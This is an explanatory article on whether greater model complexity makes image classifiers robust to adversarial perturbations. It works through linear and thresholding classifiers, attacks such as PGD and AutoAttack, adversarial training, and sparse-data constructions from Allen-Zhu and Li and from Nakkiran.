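# Does high model complexity make classifiers robust to adversarial perturbations?

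## What do adversarial robustness and model complexity mean?

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the classifier err. In an example from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), adding noise too faint to see makes a neural network label a photograph of a pig as an airliner. A classifier is robust on an input if no change up to a stated size makes it err.

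One old explanation for why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations is that they are too simple for their task, which implies that more complex classifiers should be more robust. Testing this idea requires defining both robustness and complexity. Complexity is harder to define because the literature uses the word for several properties that do not increase and decrease together.

### Clean error, robust error and the radius

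Write x for an input (a list of d numbers, such as pixel brightnesses), y for its true label and f for the classifier. Clean error is the share of inputs that f gets wrong as they are. Robust error is the share that f gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation δ. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, writes both as averages over the data:

clean error = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

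robust error = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and the radius r is the largest perturbation size allowed. Robust error is never below clean error, because δ = 0 is always allowed, and it never decreases as r grows. Most papers report accuracies, which are one minus these errors.

Both errors count mistakes against the true label. If a classifier gives every input the same label, no perturbation can change its output, but its robust error is still 50% when there are two equally common classes.

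The size of δ depends on the norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of δ₁² + … + δ_d². The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. An l-infinity limit lets an attacker change every pixel value slightly, while an l2 limit restricts the overall size of the change, which the attacker may spread over many values or concentrate in one. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values per image, each between 0 and 1. The usual radii there are 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l2 norm. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, well over the l2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 limit but is about sixteen times the l-infinity limit. So neither kind of robustness implies the other at these radii.

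*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at l-infinity radius 8/255 has a clean error of 6.4% and a robust error of 24.7%. The best classifier with no defence has a clean error of 0.5%.

Comparing models at a single radius can also mislead, because a larger model may be more robust at that radius but not at another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue that robust accuracy is a curve over the radius and that two models' curves can cross. When they varied the l2 radius away from the leaderboard's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved five or more places in the ranking.

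### How far a small change can move a linear score

For linear classifiers, robust error has an exact formula. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and uses the score's sign to predict the label, +1 or −1. If the true label is y, the prediction is correct when y(w·x + b) > 0. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever x is, so the attacker tries to make w·δ as large as possible in size, with the sign opposite to y.

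With an l2 limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ r‖w‖₂. The attacker reaches this bound by pointing δ along w or directly against it. With an l-infinity limit, each term w_iδ_i is at most r|w_i|, so the sum is at most r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm. The attacker reaches that one by moving every coordinate by r in the direction given by the sign of its weight. In both cases the largest shift is r times what mathematicians call the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*: the l2 norm for l2 perturbations and the l1 norm for l-infinity ones. An input withstands every perturbation within the radius exactly when

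y(w·x + b) > r‖w‖\*

and the robust error is the probability that this inequality fails.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why small perturbations can have large effects in high dimensions. If a linear classifier's n weights have average magnitude m, an l-infinity perturbation of radius r can move the score by up to r·m·n. This maximum shift grows with n, even though no coordinate changes by more than r.

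For example, suppose each of 100 coordinates equals 0.3y plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Each coordinate alone predicts y poorly, but their sum predicts it well because it has mean 30y and standard deviation 10. A classifier that uses this sum has the same clean error as one that uses a single strong coordinate equal to 3y plus the same noise, since the signal in both cases is three standard deviations from the boundary.

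| Evidence used | Clean error | Error under random changes of ±0.6 | Robust error, l-infinity radius 0.6 | Robust error, l2 radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak coordinates, weight 1 each | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 strong coordinate, weight 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The l1 norm of a hundred unit weights is 100, so the l-infinity attack moves the sum by 60 and changes a typical score from +30 to −30. The l2 norm of the same weights is only 10, so an l2 attack of radius 0.6 moves the sum by 6. Many weak weights therefore make a classifier especially vulnerable to l-infinity perturbations, but these two classifiers are equally robust in the l2 norm. Real data can behave like the first row. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. An l-infinity attack of radius 0.25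 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

The column for random changes shows why a classifier can withstand random noise but not an attack. Random signs mostly cancel, so a hundred random changes of ±0.6 add up to about 6, while a hundred chosen ones add up to 60. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved that, measured in the l2 norm, a linear classifier in d dimensions tolerates random noise larger than the smallest harmful perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. On a task of telling 4s from 5s, with images scaled to length 1, they measured a robustness of 0.97 to random noise and 0.08 to chosen perturbations.

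Training on random noise does little to protect a classifier against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network that had an error rate of 89.4% under attack. Training with two kinds of random noise gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on adversarial perturbations lowered the rate to 17.9%.

### Attacks, and training against them

A neural network has no such formula, so an attacker has to search. Near a given input, the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the network's penalty for a wrong answer rises fastest) plays the part that w plays above. Moving every coordinate by r according to the sign of the gradient is the fast gradient sign method, which is exact for logistic regression and only a guess for a deep network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

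δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ), −r, r )

Here α is the step size, and clipping brings any coordinate that has moved beyond the radius back within it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked training images using typical settings for CIFAR-10: a random start, ten steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255.

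Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ, with L for the loss:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The trainer draws a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current network, and updates θ using the perturbed examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues instead offered empirical evidence. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Gradient search is therefore unlikely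 to find a much worse perturbation, though one could still exist.

Every measured robust error is a lower bound on the true one, because a successful attack proves an input vulnerable, but a failed attack may just be weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss. They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not change when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four breaks it. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower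 robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

If larger networks were merely harder to attack by gradient, a weak test would make them look more robust. For example, multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can round the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to search in. Croce and Hein measured one CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy at 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the four attacks together. AutoAttack is still the common standard, but its designers meant it as a minimal test. Scionis and colleagues object that it doesn't show how far its result is from the worst case, and their own combinations of attacks matched or beat it on most of 13 defences.

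### Senses of complexity

In most theorems, model complexity means the function class, that is, whether the classifier may be nonlinear or must be a single weighted sum. Experimenters more often mean capacity, the size of a network, which they measure by the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by depth (the number of layers) and width (the number of features per layer). Complexity can also mean running time, the number of steps needed to classify one input.

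A classifier can be nonlinear while being hardly more complex in the other senses. Nakkiran considers inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values before summing undoes any l-infinity perturbation of radius below 1. This classifier is nonlinear, but it has no extra parameters and takes barely longer to run. In a different construction from the same paper, any robust classifier must run for exponential time.

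A deeper network can also have fewer parameters than a shallower one, so which is more complex depends on the measure. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained all belong to a family called WideResNet. One has depth 82, width factor 4 and 20 million parameters, while another has depth 28, width factor 12 and 53 million parameters.

Mixture-of-experts networks can gain parameters without a matching increase in running time, because they contain many sub-networks and send each input through only a few. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, used them to add parameters while keeping the amount of computation roughly constant. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, these models were more robust than conventional models that used the same amount of computation. This is some evidence that parameter count affects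 robustness independently of running time, although the architecture also changed.

How complex a robust classifier must be is a separate question from how hard it is to learn. Nakkiran distinguishes three possible explanations for the shortage of robust classifiers: learning one may take more data, it may take more computation, or the classifier itself may have to be more complex. A small, fast robust classifier could exist that no known training method finds.

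### Three claims, and where they came from

The view that robustness comes with complexity runs together three claims.

Complexity permits robustness if a classifier with low robust error exists in a richer class. For neural networks, a weak form of this claim is easy to establish. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including a robust one, as closely as desired. They added that the theorem doesn't establish whether training will find such a function.

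Robustness requires complexity if no classifier in the simpler class has low robust error. Showing this requires ruling out every simple classifier, and the result depends on the data, the norm and the perturbation radius.

The remaining claim is that increasing a model's size makes it more robust after training. This claim concerns the classifier that training produces, and it can be false even when the other two are true, because training may not find the robust classifier that the larger network could represent. It can also be true when robustness does not require size, for instance if large networks are easier to train.

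Early speculation attributed classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations to too much complexity, in the form of extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues instead blamed the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Fawzi and colleagues then formalised this idea mathematically, identifying the cause as the low flexibility of classifiers relative to the difficulty of the task.

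Their running example uses images of a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel of a vertical image also carries a small extra brightness a, and every pixel of a horizontal image carries −a. A linear classifier can reach zero clean error by adding up the pixels, but only because of this difference in brightness. With four pixels and a = 0.05, an l2 perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to flip its answer, and no error-free linear classifier does better on average. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. For a two-by-two image, theirs computes (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), the product of the differences between diagonally opposite pixels. This product is positive for vertical lines and negative for horizontal ones, and the extra brightness cancels out. Flipping the quadratic classifier's answer takes a perturbation of length 0.71. The example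 shows that, for this task, a classifier more complex than a linear one can be robust, and that an error-free classifier must be more complex than a linear one to be this robust.

The dual-norm formula gives a general limit on the robustness of linear classifiers. The l2 distance from a correctly classified input to the boundary is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier makes no errors, and b = 0, the average distance is at most half the distance between the class means. An accurate linear classifier therefore cannot be robust when the class means are nearly equal. For quadratic classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues derived a usually much looser limit that depends on how pairs of coordinates vary together.

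A higher limit on robustness does not guarantee that a trained classifier will be more robust. In the paper's experiments on the 4-versus-5 task, the average smallest harmful perturbation grew from 0.08 for a linear classifier to 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.24 for a cubic one. On airplanes versus automobiles from CIFAR-10, the limits were about 0.06 for linear classifiers and 0.87 for quadratic ones, but the trained classifiers reached only 0.04 and 0.03. Going from one layer to two clearly made neural networks more robust, but adding a third layer hardly helped, and widening a one-layer network made almost no difference. So although the paper ties fragility to low flexibility, some of its more flexible trained models were no more robust.

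None of those models had adversarial training. Two years later, Mądry and colleagues trained models adversarially and reported that greater capacity improves robustness. In their illustration, a straight line can separate two sets of points but still cut through the small squares of allowed perturbations around them, so a boundary that avoids every square has to bend.

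## How does a sparse signal let a nonlinear classifier be robust where a linear one is not?

A linear classifier is vulnerable because many small changes to its input add up. If only a few coordinates carry signal in each input, and they differ from one input to the next, a nonlinear classifier can discard the small values before adding up the rest. This removes most of the attacker's changes. A linear classifier can't do this because its weight on each coordinate is the same for every input.

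Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, built a model of data in which this difference can be proved. They took the result as strong support for the view that robustness needs more complex models, but how strong that support is depends on which sense of complexity they mean.

### A model of sparse inputs

Every input has the form

x = Mz + noise

Here z is a hidden list of d numbers, nearly all of them zero. M is a d-by-d matrix whose columns form the dictionary, the set of feature directions that make up the inputs. For example, an image patch might be made of a few edges out of thousands of possible ones. The columns of M have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so M preserves lengths, and without noise, multiplying an input x by the transpose of M recovers the hidden list (Mᵀx = z).

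The coordinates of z are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. About k of them are active, meaning nonzero, and k is smaller than √d. Each active coordinate has a size between 1/√k and 1. Many sit near the lower end and a few can be as large as 1, and z as a whole has a length of about 1. The label is

y = sign(w·z)

where all the weights w_i have similar sizes, so no single feature decides the label. Without noise this is an easy problem: the linear classifier with score w·(Mᵀx) has a clean error of zero.

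### The two radii

Because M preserves lengths, an l2 perturbation δ of the input becomes a perturbation Mᵀδ of the same length in the hidden coordinates. By the dual-norm formula, an attacker can move the linear score by up to r‖w‖₂, or about r√d for weights near 1. The score is typically about 1, since it is the sum of k terms of size 1/√k with random signs. A radius of a few times 1/√d is therefore enough to flip the classification of most inputs.

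The thresholding classifier sets small hidden coordinates to zero before adding up:

f(x) = Σ w_i · (Mᵀx)_i · 1{ |(Mᵀx)_i| ≥ 1/(2√k) }

Suppose the radius r is below 1/(2√k). No hidden coordinate can move by more than r, so an inactive coordinate can't reach the threshold, and an active one can't fall below it because it starts at 1/√k or more. The attacker can still shift the active coordinates, but there are only about k of them, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the score moves by at most about r√k.

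A shift of that size flips the predicted label only for inputs whose score was already near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li show that the share of inputs with a score within t of zero is at most a constant times (t + 1/√k). Setting t = r√k gives a robust error of order r√k + 1/√k, which is small when k is large and r is well below 1/√k.

The linear classifier fails at a perturbation radius of order 1/√d, while the thresholding classifier withstands any radius well below 1/√k. These two scales differ by a factor of √(d/k), which is large only when the signal is sparse.

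### An example with 10,000 features

Suppose there are d = 10,000 features, and each input has exactly 25 active features, each equal to +0.2 or −0.2. The weights are +1 or −1, and the threshold is 0.1. The score is then 0.2 times a sum of 25 random signs, so its standard deviation is 1. Because 25 is odd, the score's absolute value is at least 0.2.

At an l2 radius of 0.03, the attacker can move the linear score by 0.03 × √10,000 = 3, which flips more than 99% of inputs. With the thresholding classifier, the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.03, so inactive coordinates stay below the threshold and active ones keep a size of at least 0.17. The score can then move by at most 0.03 × √25 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 needed to flip any input.

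| l2 radius | Largest shift, linear | Robust error, linear | Largest shift, thresholding | Robust error, thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.005 | 0% |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | 31% | 0.015 | 0% |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 58% | 0.04 | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3 | over 99% | 0.15 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 5 | over 99% | 0.25 | 31% |

As the perturbation radius grows, the 31% of inputs with a score of +0.2 or −0.2 are the first that can be misclassified. This happens at radius 0.002 for the linear classifier and 0.04 for the thresholding one, which is √(10,000/25) = 20 times larger.

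A linear classifier with different weights could not do much better. For any weights v of length 1, v·x has a standard deviation of 0.01 across inputs, so by Chebyshev's inequality at least eight inputs in nine have v·x between −0.03 and 0.03. Each such input x has a mirror image −x, which is equally common and has the opposite label. If x is the positive one, a classifier with offset b withstands the attack on both only if v·x + b > 0.03 and −v·x + b < −0.03. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives v·x > 0.03, a contradiction. The attacker therefore succeeds on at least one input of every such pair, so every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 44%, close to the 50% of a classifier that ignores its input.

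Random noise alone can make the two classifiers perform differently. Independent noise with standard deviation 0.01 on each of the 10,000 coordinates is about as long as the signal. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the linear score, which raises the linear classifier's clean error from zero to about 25%. The thresholding classifier removes the noise on all the inactive coordinates, and its clean error is about one in 100,000.

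Rounding each coordinate to the nearest of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 works better here than thresholding, because it undoes any perturbation of radius below 0.1, much like the rounding classifier in Nakkiran's example. But rounding relies on every active coordinate having the same known size, which the general model doesn't guarantee.

No classifier can be robust to much larger perturbations. If an input has score +0.2, switching off a feature that contributes +0.2 and switching on one that contributes −0.2 gives a legitimate input with score −0.2 and the opposite label, only 0.28 away. A perturbation of length 0.15 can move either input to the midpoint between them, where a classifier must give both the same label and so get one wrong. The best achievable robustness is therefore of order 1/√k, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out for the general model.

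### The same comparison in the l-infinity norm

For l-infinity perturbations, the choice of dictionary M matters because M preserves a perturbation's Euclidean length but not necessarily the size of its largest coordinate. In the simplest case, M is the identity matrix, so each feature is one input coordinate.

An l-infinity attacker can then move each of the 10,000 terms of the linear score by r. At r = 0.005 the score moves by 50, ten times its largest possible value, so the classification of every input flips. The mirror-image argument also works here, with Markov's inequality in place of Chebyshev's, and gives a robust error of at least 45% for every linear classifier. In the thresholding classifier, the attacker can move only the 25 active terms, so the score moves by at most 0.125 and no classification flips. This classifier is robust at any radius below 0.008, whereas the linear classifier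 starts to misclassify inputs at 0.00002. The ratio between these radii is 400, or d/k, compared with √(d/k) in the l2 norm.

Much of this advantage disappears if each feature is spread across the whole input. Suppose every entry of M is +0.01 or −0.01. An l-infinity perturbation of radius r can then have an l2 length of 100r and point along a single feature, so a radius of 0.001 is enough to lift an inactive coordinate to the threshold. The advantage falls to roughly √(d/k). Allen-Zhu and Li's l-infinity theorem therefore assumes that the rows and columns of M have small sums.

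Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) had earlier studied the l-infinity version of the idea in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*. They put a filter in front of a linear classifier with weights w. The filter writes the input in a fixed basis, keeps the K largest of its N coefficients and sets the others to zero. Without the filter, an attack of radius r shifts the score by r‖w‖₁. With it, only the part of w along the K surviving basis directions affects the shift. For randomly drawn weights, they proved that the filter multiplies the attack's effect by about K/N if the attacker doesn't know about the filter, and by K/N times a power of log N if the attacker does.

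The proof works only if the attack does not change which coefficients survive. This is guaranteed if the smallest true coefficient exceeds 2rL, where L is the largest sum of absolute values in any basis direction. That bound is easier to satisfy with localised patterns, such as wavelets, than with waves that cover the whole image.

Marzi and colleagues tested the filter on MNIST 3s and 7s, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. An attack of radius 0.25 cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to zero. When the filter kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point if the attack ignored the filter and about 4 if it took the filter into account. The second attack took a single step and was exact only if the same coefficients survived the filter afterwards, so a longer search might do more damage. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) extends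 the analysis to neural networks by treating them as linear near each input.

### Why low-degree polynomials also fail

Linear classifiers fail here, but slightly more complex ones might succeed. A natural candidate is a classifier that cubes each coordinate before summing, since cubing shrinks small numbers much more than large ones.

This idea works well in the l2 norm when all active coordinates have the same size. In the example above, we can replace each hidden coordinate t with 62.5t³ − 937.5t⁵. This polynomial equals 0.2 at t = 0.2, has zero slope there, and is below 0.002 at t = 0.03. An l2 attack of radius 0.03 moves the resulting score by less than 0.05 and changes no predicted labels. A degree-five polynomial with no threshold is therefore robust in an example where no linear classifier is.

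Allen-Zhu and Li explain in a footnote why the trick fails in their general model, where active coordinates range in size from 1/√k to 1. The label depends on the weighted sum of these coordinates, so a coordinate of size 1 has to count for much more than one of size 1/√k. The polynomial must therefore follow the line t over most of the interval from −1 to 1 and still flatten out in a narrow gap around zero. A low-degree polynomial can't do both, because staying close to the line outside the gap forces it to stay close inside the gap too.

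Approximating the sign function gives an idea of the polynomial degree required. The function jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, and the polynomial must approximate it everywhere except within a distance a of zero. The bounds in *Polynomial approximation on disjoint segments and amplification of approximation* (2023) imply that, for small a, the error of the best polynomial of degree n shrinks roughly like exp(−c·n·a), where c is a constant. A useful approximation therefore needs a degree of order 1/a. For thresholding, a is of order 1/√k, so the degree must grow in proportion to √k.

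In the l-infinity norm, polynomials face a further obstacle even when the active sizes are equal. A polynomial of degree R can't be exactly zero over a whole interval. At best it shrinks a small value r to about r^R, so d inactive coordinates can together contribute about d·r^R, which grows with d at a fixed radius. With M the identity and d = 10,000, the quintic above still flips no predictions at l-infinity radius 0.005, but at radius 0.008 the inactive coordinates alone can move the score by 0.32.

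Allen-Zhu and Li's lower bound makes this general. It covers polynomials of any constant degree, including ones that multiply different coordinates together, and it covers the neural tangent kernel, a simplified model of a network in which the features stay at their random starting values and training changes only their weighting. The setting is the easiest one, with M the identity and no noise. At an l-infinity radius that their adversarially trained ReLU network withstands, they state that every classifier in these classes has a robust error of at least about one half. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

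For polynomials, the proof resembles the mirror-image argument for linear classifiers:

1. Choose a dense perturbation δ, one that changes every coordinate by at most r, to make the polynomial's value at δ large. Call that value λ.
2. Add a sparse input z to δ. Consider many inputs that have no active coordinates in common. The changes they cause in the polynomial's value can add up to at most about λ/r^R. If they added up to more, combining the inputs, scaled down to the permitted size, would give a dense perturbation with an effect larger than the maximum.
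3. About √d such inputs fit side by side, so a typical one changes the value by only λ/(r^R√d). When r^R is well above 1/√d, that is negligible next to λ.
4. The polynomial then has the same sign at z + δ and at −z + δ. The labels of z and −z are opposite, so the classifier gets one of the two wrong.

The paper's extension from polynomials to kernels is less secure. For the paper's two-layer network, the true tangent kernel multiplies the input by the sum of two on-off gates, one that opens for x and one that opens for −x. The paper's definition and proof use the difference of the two gates instead. With the difference, the kernel classifier returns the same value for z and −z, so it is wrong on half of all inputs before any attack, and the stated bound holds trivially. With the sum, the proof fails as written because some coefficients that it needs to be large can be zero. When the gates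 have no offset, the corrected kernel gives a linear classifier. The polynomial result still holds because the paper's lemmas apply to polynomials directly.

The statement also contains a misprint. The main text sets k = 1/d^c, but k counts active coordinates and so cannot be less than 1. In the appendix, the radius is d^(−c) and k ranges from d^(c/100) to d^(0.5−c/100), so k is a small positive power of d. The trained network withstands perturbations of radius about 1/k^1.76, so the contrast with it holds only towards the lower end of that range. For larger k, the radius in the lower bound, d^(−c), exceeds the radius the theorem guarantees for the network.

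The bound concerns very large d. The appendix requires c to be smaller than 1/200,000, so d would have to exceed 2^200,000 before the radius fell even to one half. Applying the argument directly to polynomials requires a much smaller d, but one still far from practical. For a cubic at radius 0.008, the condition that r³ exceed 1/√d means a d of about 4 trillion, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem establishes that no fixed degree is enough as d grows, but not which polynomials would fail on a 3,072-value CIFAR-10 image.

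### Which kind of complexity helps

Allen-Zhu and Li write that their theory strongly supports earlier experimental findings, for which they cite Goodfellow and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues, that "robustness against adversarial examples requires a model with higher complexity". However, Mądry and colleagues varied the capacity of networks, while a footnote in *Feature Purification* defines a function as more complex if no low-degree polynomial approximates it well. The thresholding classifier is complex in that sense because it has a jump, and so is any other function with a sharp enough jump.

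The thresholding classifier has barely more parameters than a linear classifier and takes hardly any longer to run. With M the identity, the linear classifier in the example has 10,000 weights, and the thresholding classifier adds one threshold. A general polynomial of degree five in 10,000 variables has nearly 10^18 coefficients. For large enough d, the lower bound rules out all such polynomials, yet the thresholding classifier succeeds with d + 1 parameters. So robustness in this model requires a particular nonlinearity but not a large number of parameters.

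Size can matter in one respect. If M is not the identity, a linear classifier can merge the dictionary and the weights into a single list of d numbers, because its score depends only on the product Mw. A thresholding classifier has to compute each hidden coordinate separately, so it needs the dictionary itself, a matrix of d² entries. For d = 10,000, that is 100 million numbers instead of 10,000. A standard transform, such as the wavelets that Marzi and colleagues used, avoids this extra storage, but a network that learns its dictionary from data needs it. This is a better argument for capacity than the one from polynomial degree, though the number of features fixes the amount needed, and there is no reason in this model to expect further gains beyond it.

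A two-layer ReLU network with two units per feature has enough room:

f(x) = Σ w_i · [ ReLU((Mᵀx)_i − b) − ReLU(−(Mᵀx)_i − b) ]

Each pair of units outputs zero unless its hidden coordinate exceeds b in size. Unlike the thresholding classifier, it also subtracts b from the size of every value that passes. In the example, b = 0.1 would halve the smallest score to 0.1, and an attack of radius 0.03 could then flip it. Setting b = 0.04 leaves a smallest score of 0.16, just above the 0.15 by which the attacker can change it. So 20,000 hidden units are enough to represent a robust classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that adversarial training finds one and that ordinary training does not.

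Marzi and colleagues had used nearly the same construction but drawn almost the opposite lesson. They believed that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, not because they are too complex, but they didn't conclude that the remedy was a bigger model. The two papers agree that zeroing small coefficients helps and that a weighted sum can't do this, but they differ on whether to call that step "complexity".

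A result on wide networks is also evidence against equating complexity with size. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values, the regime that the neural tangent kernel describes. It proves that for inputs of length 1, an l2 perturbation of order 1/√d in the direction of the gradient flips the prediction. Up to logarithmic factors, the same radius defeats a linear classifier in the sparse model, and for a similar reason. The network's output is of order 1, while its gradient has length of order √d. With high probability over the random starting values, every network in this regime has a robust error of at least 90%, whatever the data and whether or not training was adversarial.

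Their theorem covers widths from d^2.4 up to an exponential function of d^0.24, so adding units within that range doesn't help. The range may be empty at realistic sizes because, ignoring constants, the lower limit exceeds the upper one until d reaches about 3 million. Their experiments are more directly relevant. Robust accuracy on trained networks dropped sharply at radii around 1/√d, and it improved as they let the weights move further from their starting values. The improvement fits the sparse model, in which a robust network has to align its units with the dictionary, and units that barely move from random directions can't.

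If the nonlinearity matters more than size, adding a thresholding step to a finished network should make it more robust without any new weights. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this in *MeanSparse*. They froze the weights of adversarially trained networks and inserted an operation before the activation functions. If a feature value is less than α standard deviations from that feature's average over the training set, the operation replaces it with the average. Otherwise, it leaves the value unchanged. The whole network uses one value of α, and the averages and standard deviations come from a single pass over the training data.

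| Data and norm | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 93.68%, 93.63% | 73.71%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 95.54%, 95.49% | 84.97%, 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 75.22%, 75.17% | 42.67%, 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 78.92%, 78.86% | 59.56%, 62.12% |

The gains are modest, and part of them may come from weaker attacks, because the gradient is zero inside the flat zone. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that robustness also improved against attacks that don't use the network's gradients. An attack they designed around the inserted operation reduced the gains only slightly. The operation didn't bring the expected gain in networks without adversarial training, so thresholding alone is not enough when the underlying features are fragile.

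Too much thresholding also does harm. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a gradient attack rose from 73.87% to 74.74% as α went from zero to 0.25, then fell to 72.37% at α = 0.5, presumably because the wider zone had begun to erase signal. At well-chosen settings, thresholding lifted a plain WideResNet slightly above a more elaborate variant without it, with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 71.41% against 71.07%.

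## Can a robust classifier have to be far more complex than an accurate one?

In the sparse model, a robust classifier needs little more than a threshold beyond what an accurate linear classifier has. Nakkiran's second construction shows that the gap in complexity can be much larger.

Both constructions concern the complexity of the classifier itself, not the data or computation needed to learn it. Nakkiran assumes that robust classifiers exist for tasks such as image recognition, because people seem to perform these tasks robustly.

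### Adding up 40,000 weak coordinates

In Construction 1, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49.

The obvious classifier adds up the coordinates and outputs the sign of the sum. Each coordinate contributes 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average in the direction of the label, so with n = 40,000 the sum has mean 800y and a standard deviation of about 200. The classifier is wrong only when the sum is at least four standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the wrong label, which happens on about 0.003% of inputs. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every coordinate raise the error rate only to about 0.006%.

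An l-infinity attack of radius 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, which is 25 times its mean, so the robust error is nearly 100%. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before summing undoes the attack, so the robust error falls to the clean error of 0.003%.

The paper gives the mean per coordinate as 0.01 instead of 0.02, and this error affects its theorem. The theorem states that linear classifiers fail at every radius between 0.01 and 1, but the plain sum becomes robust as n grows for radii between 0.01 and 0.02.

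At larger radii, no other choice of weights rescues a linear classifier. By the dual-norm formula, a classifier with weights w withstands an attack of radius 0.5 only if y(w·x) > ½‖w‖₁. Write z_i for y·x_i, which is +1 with probability 0.51 and −1 otherwise. The left side is then w·z, and a short argument limits how often it can be large enough:

1. Generate each z_i in two stages. With probability 0.02, fix it at +1. Otherwise, toss a fair coin for its sign. The total probability of +1 is 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51, as it should be.
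2. On average, the fixed coordinates carry 2% of the total weight ‖w‖₁. By Markov's inequality, they carry more than half of it with probability at most 0.02/0.5 = 4%.
3. In all other cases, the fixed coordinates contribute at most ½‖w‖₁ to w·z. The coin-toss coordinates then have to add a positive amount, and by symmetry they do so at most half the time.

The classifier therefore withstands the attack on at most 4% + 48% = 52% of inputs, so its robust error is at least 48%. An offset doesn't change the bound, because it helps with one label and hurts with the other. Nakkiran's own proof uses a concentration inequality and gives a weaker bound of about 11% at this radius, which is still enough to show that the robust error of linear classifiers does not go to zero as n grows.

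### The tradeoff between clean and robust error

A linear classifier can get close to the 48% limit by using a single coordinate, but then its clean error is 49% too. Adding more coordinates lowers the clean error and raises the robust error.

| Coordinates in the sum | Clean error | Robust error at l-infinity radius 0.5 | Robust error with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 86.7% | 48.5% |
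| 11 | 47.3% | 96.2% | 47.3% |
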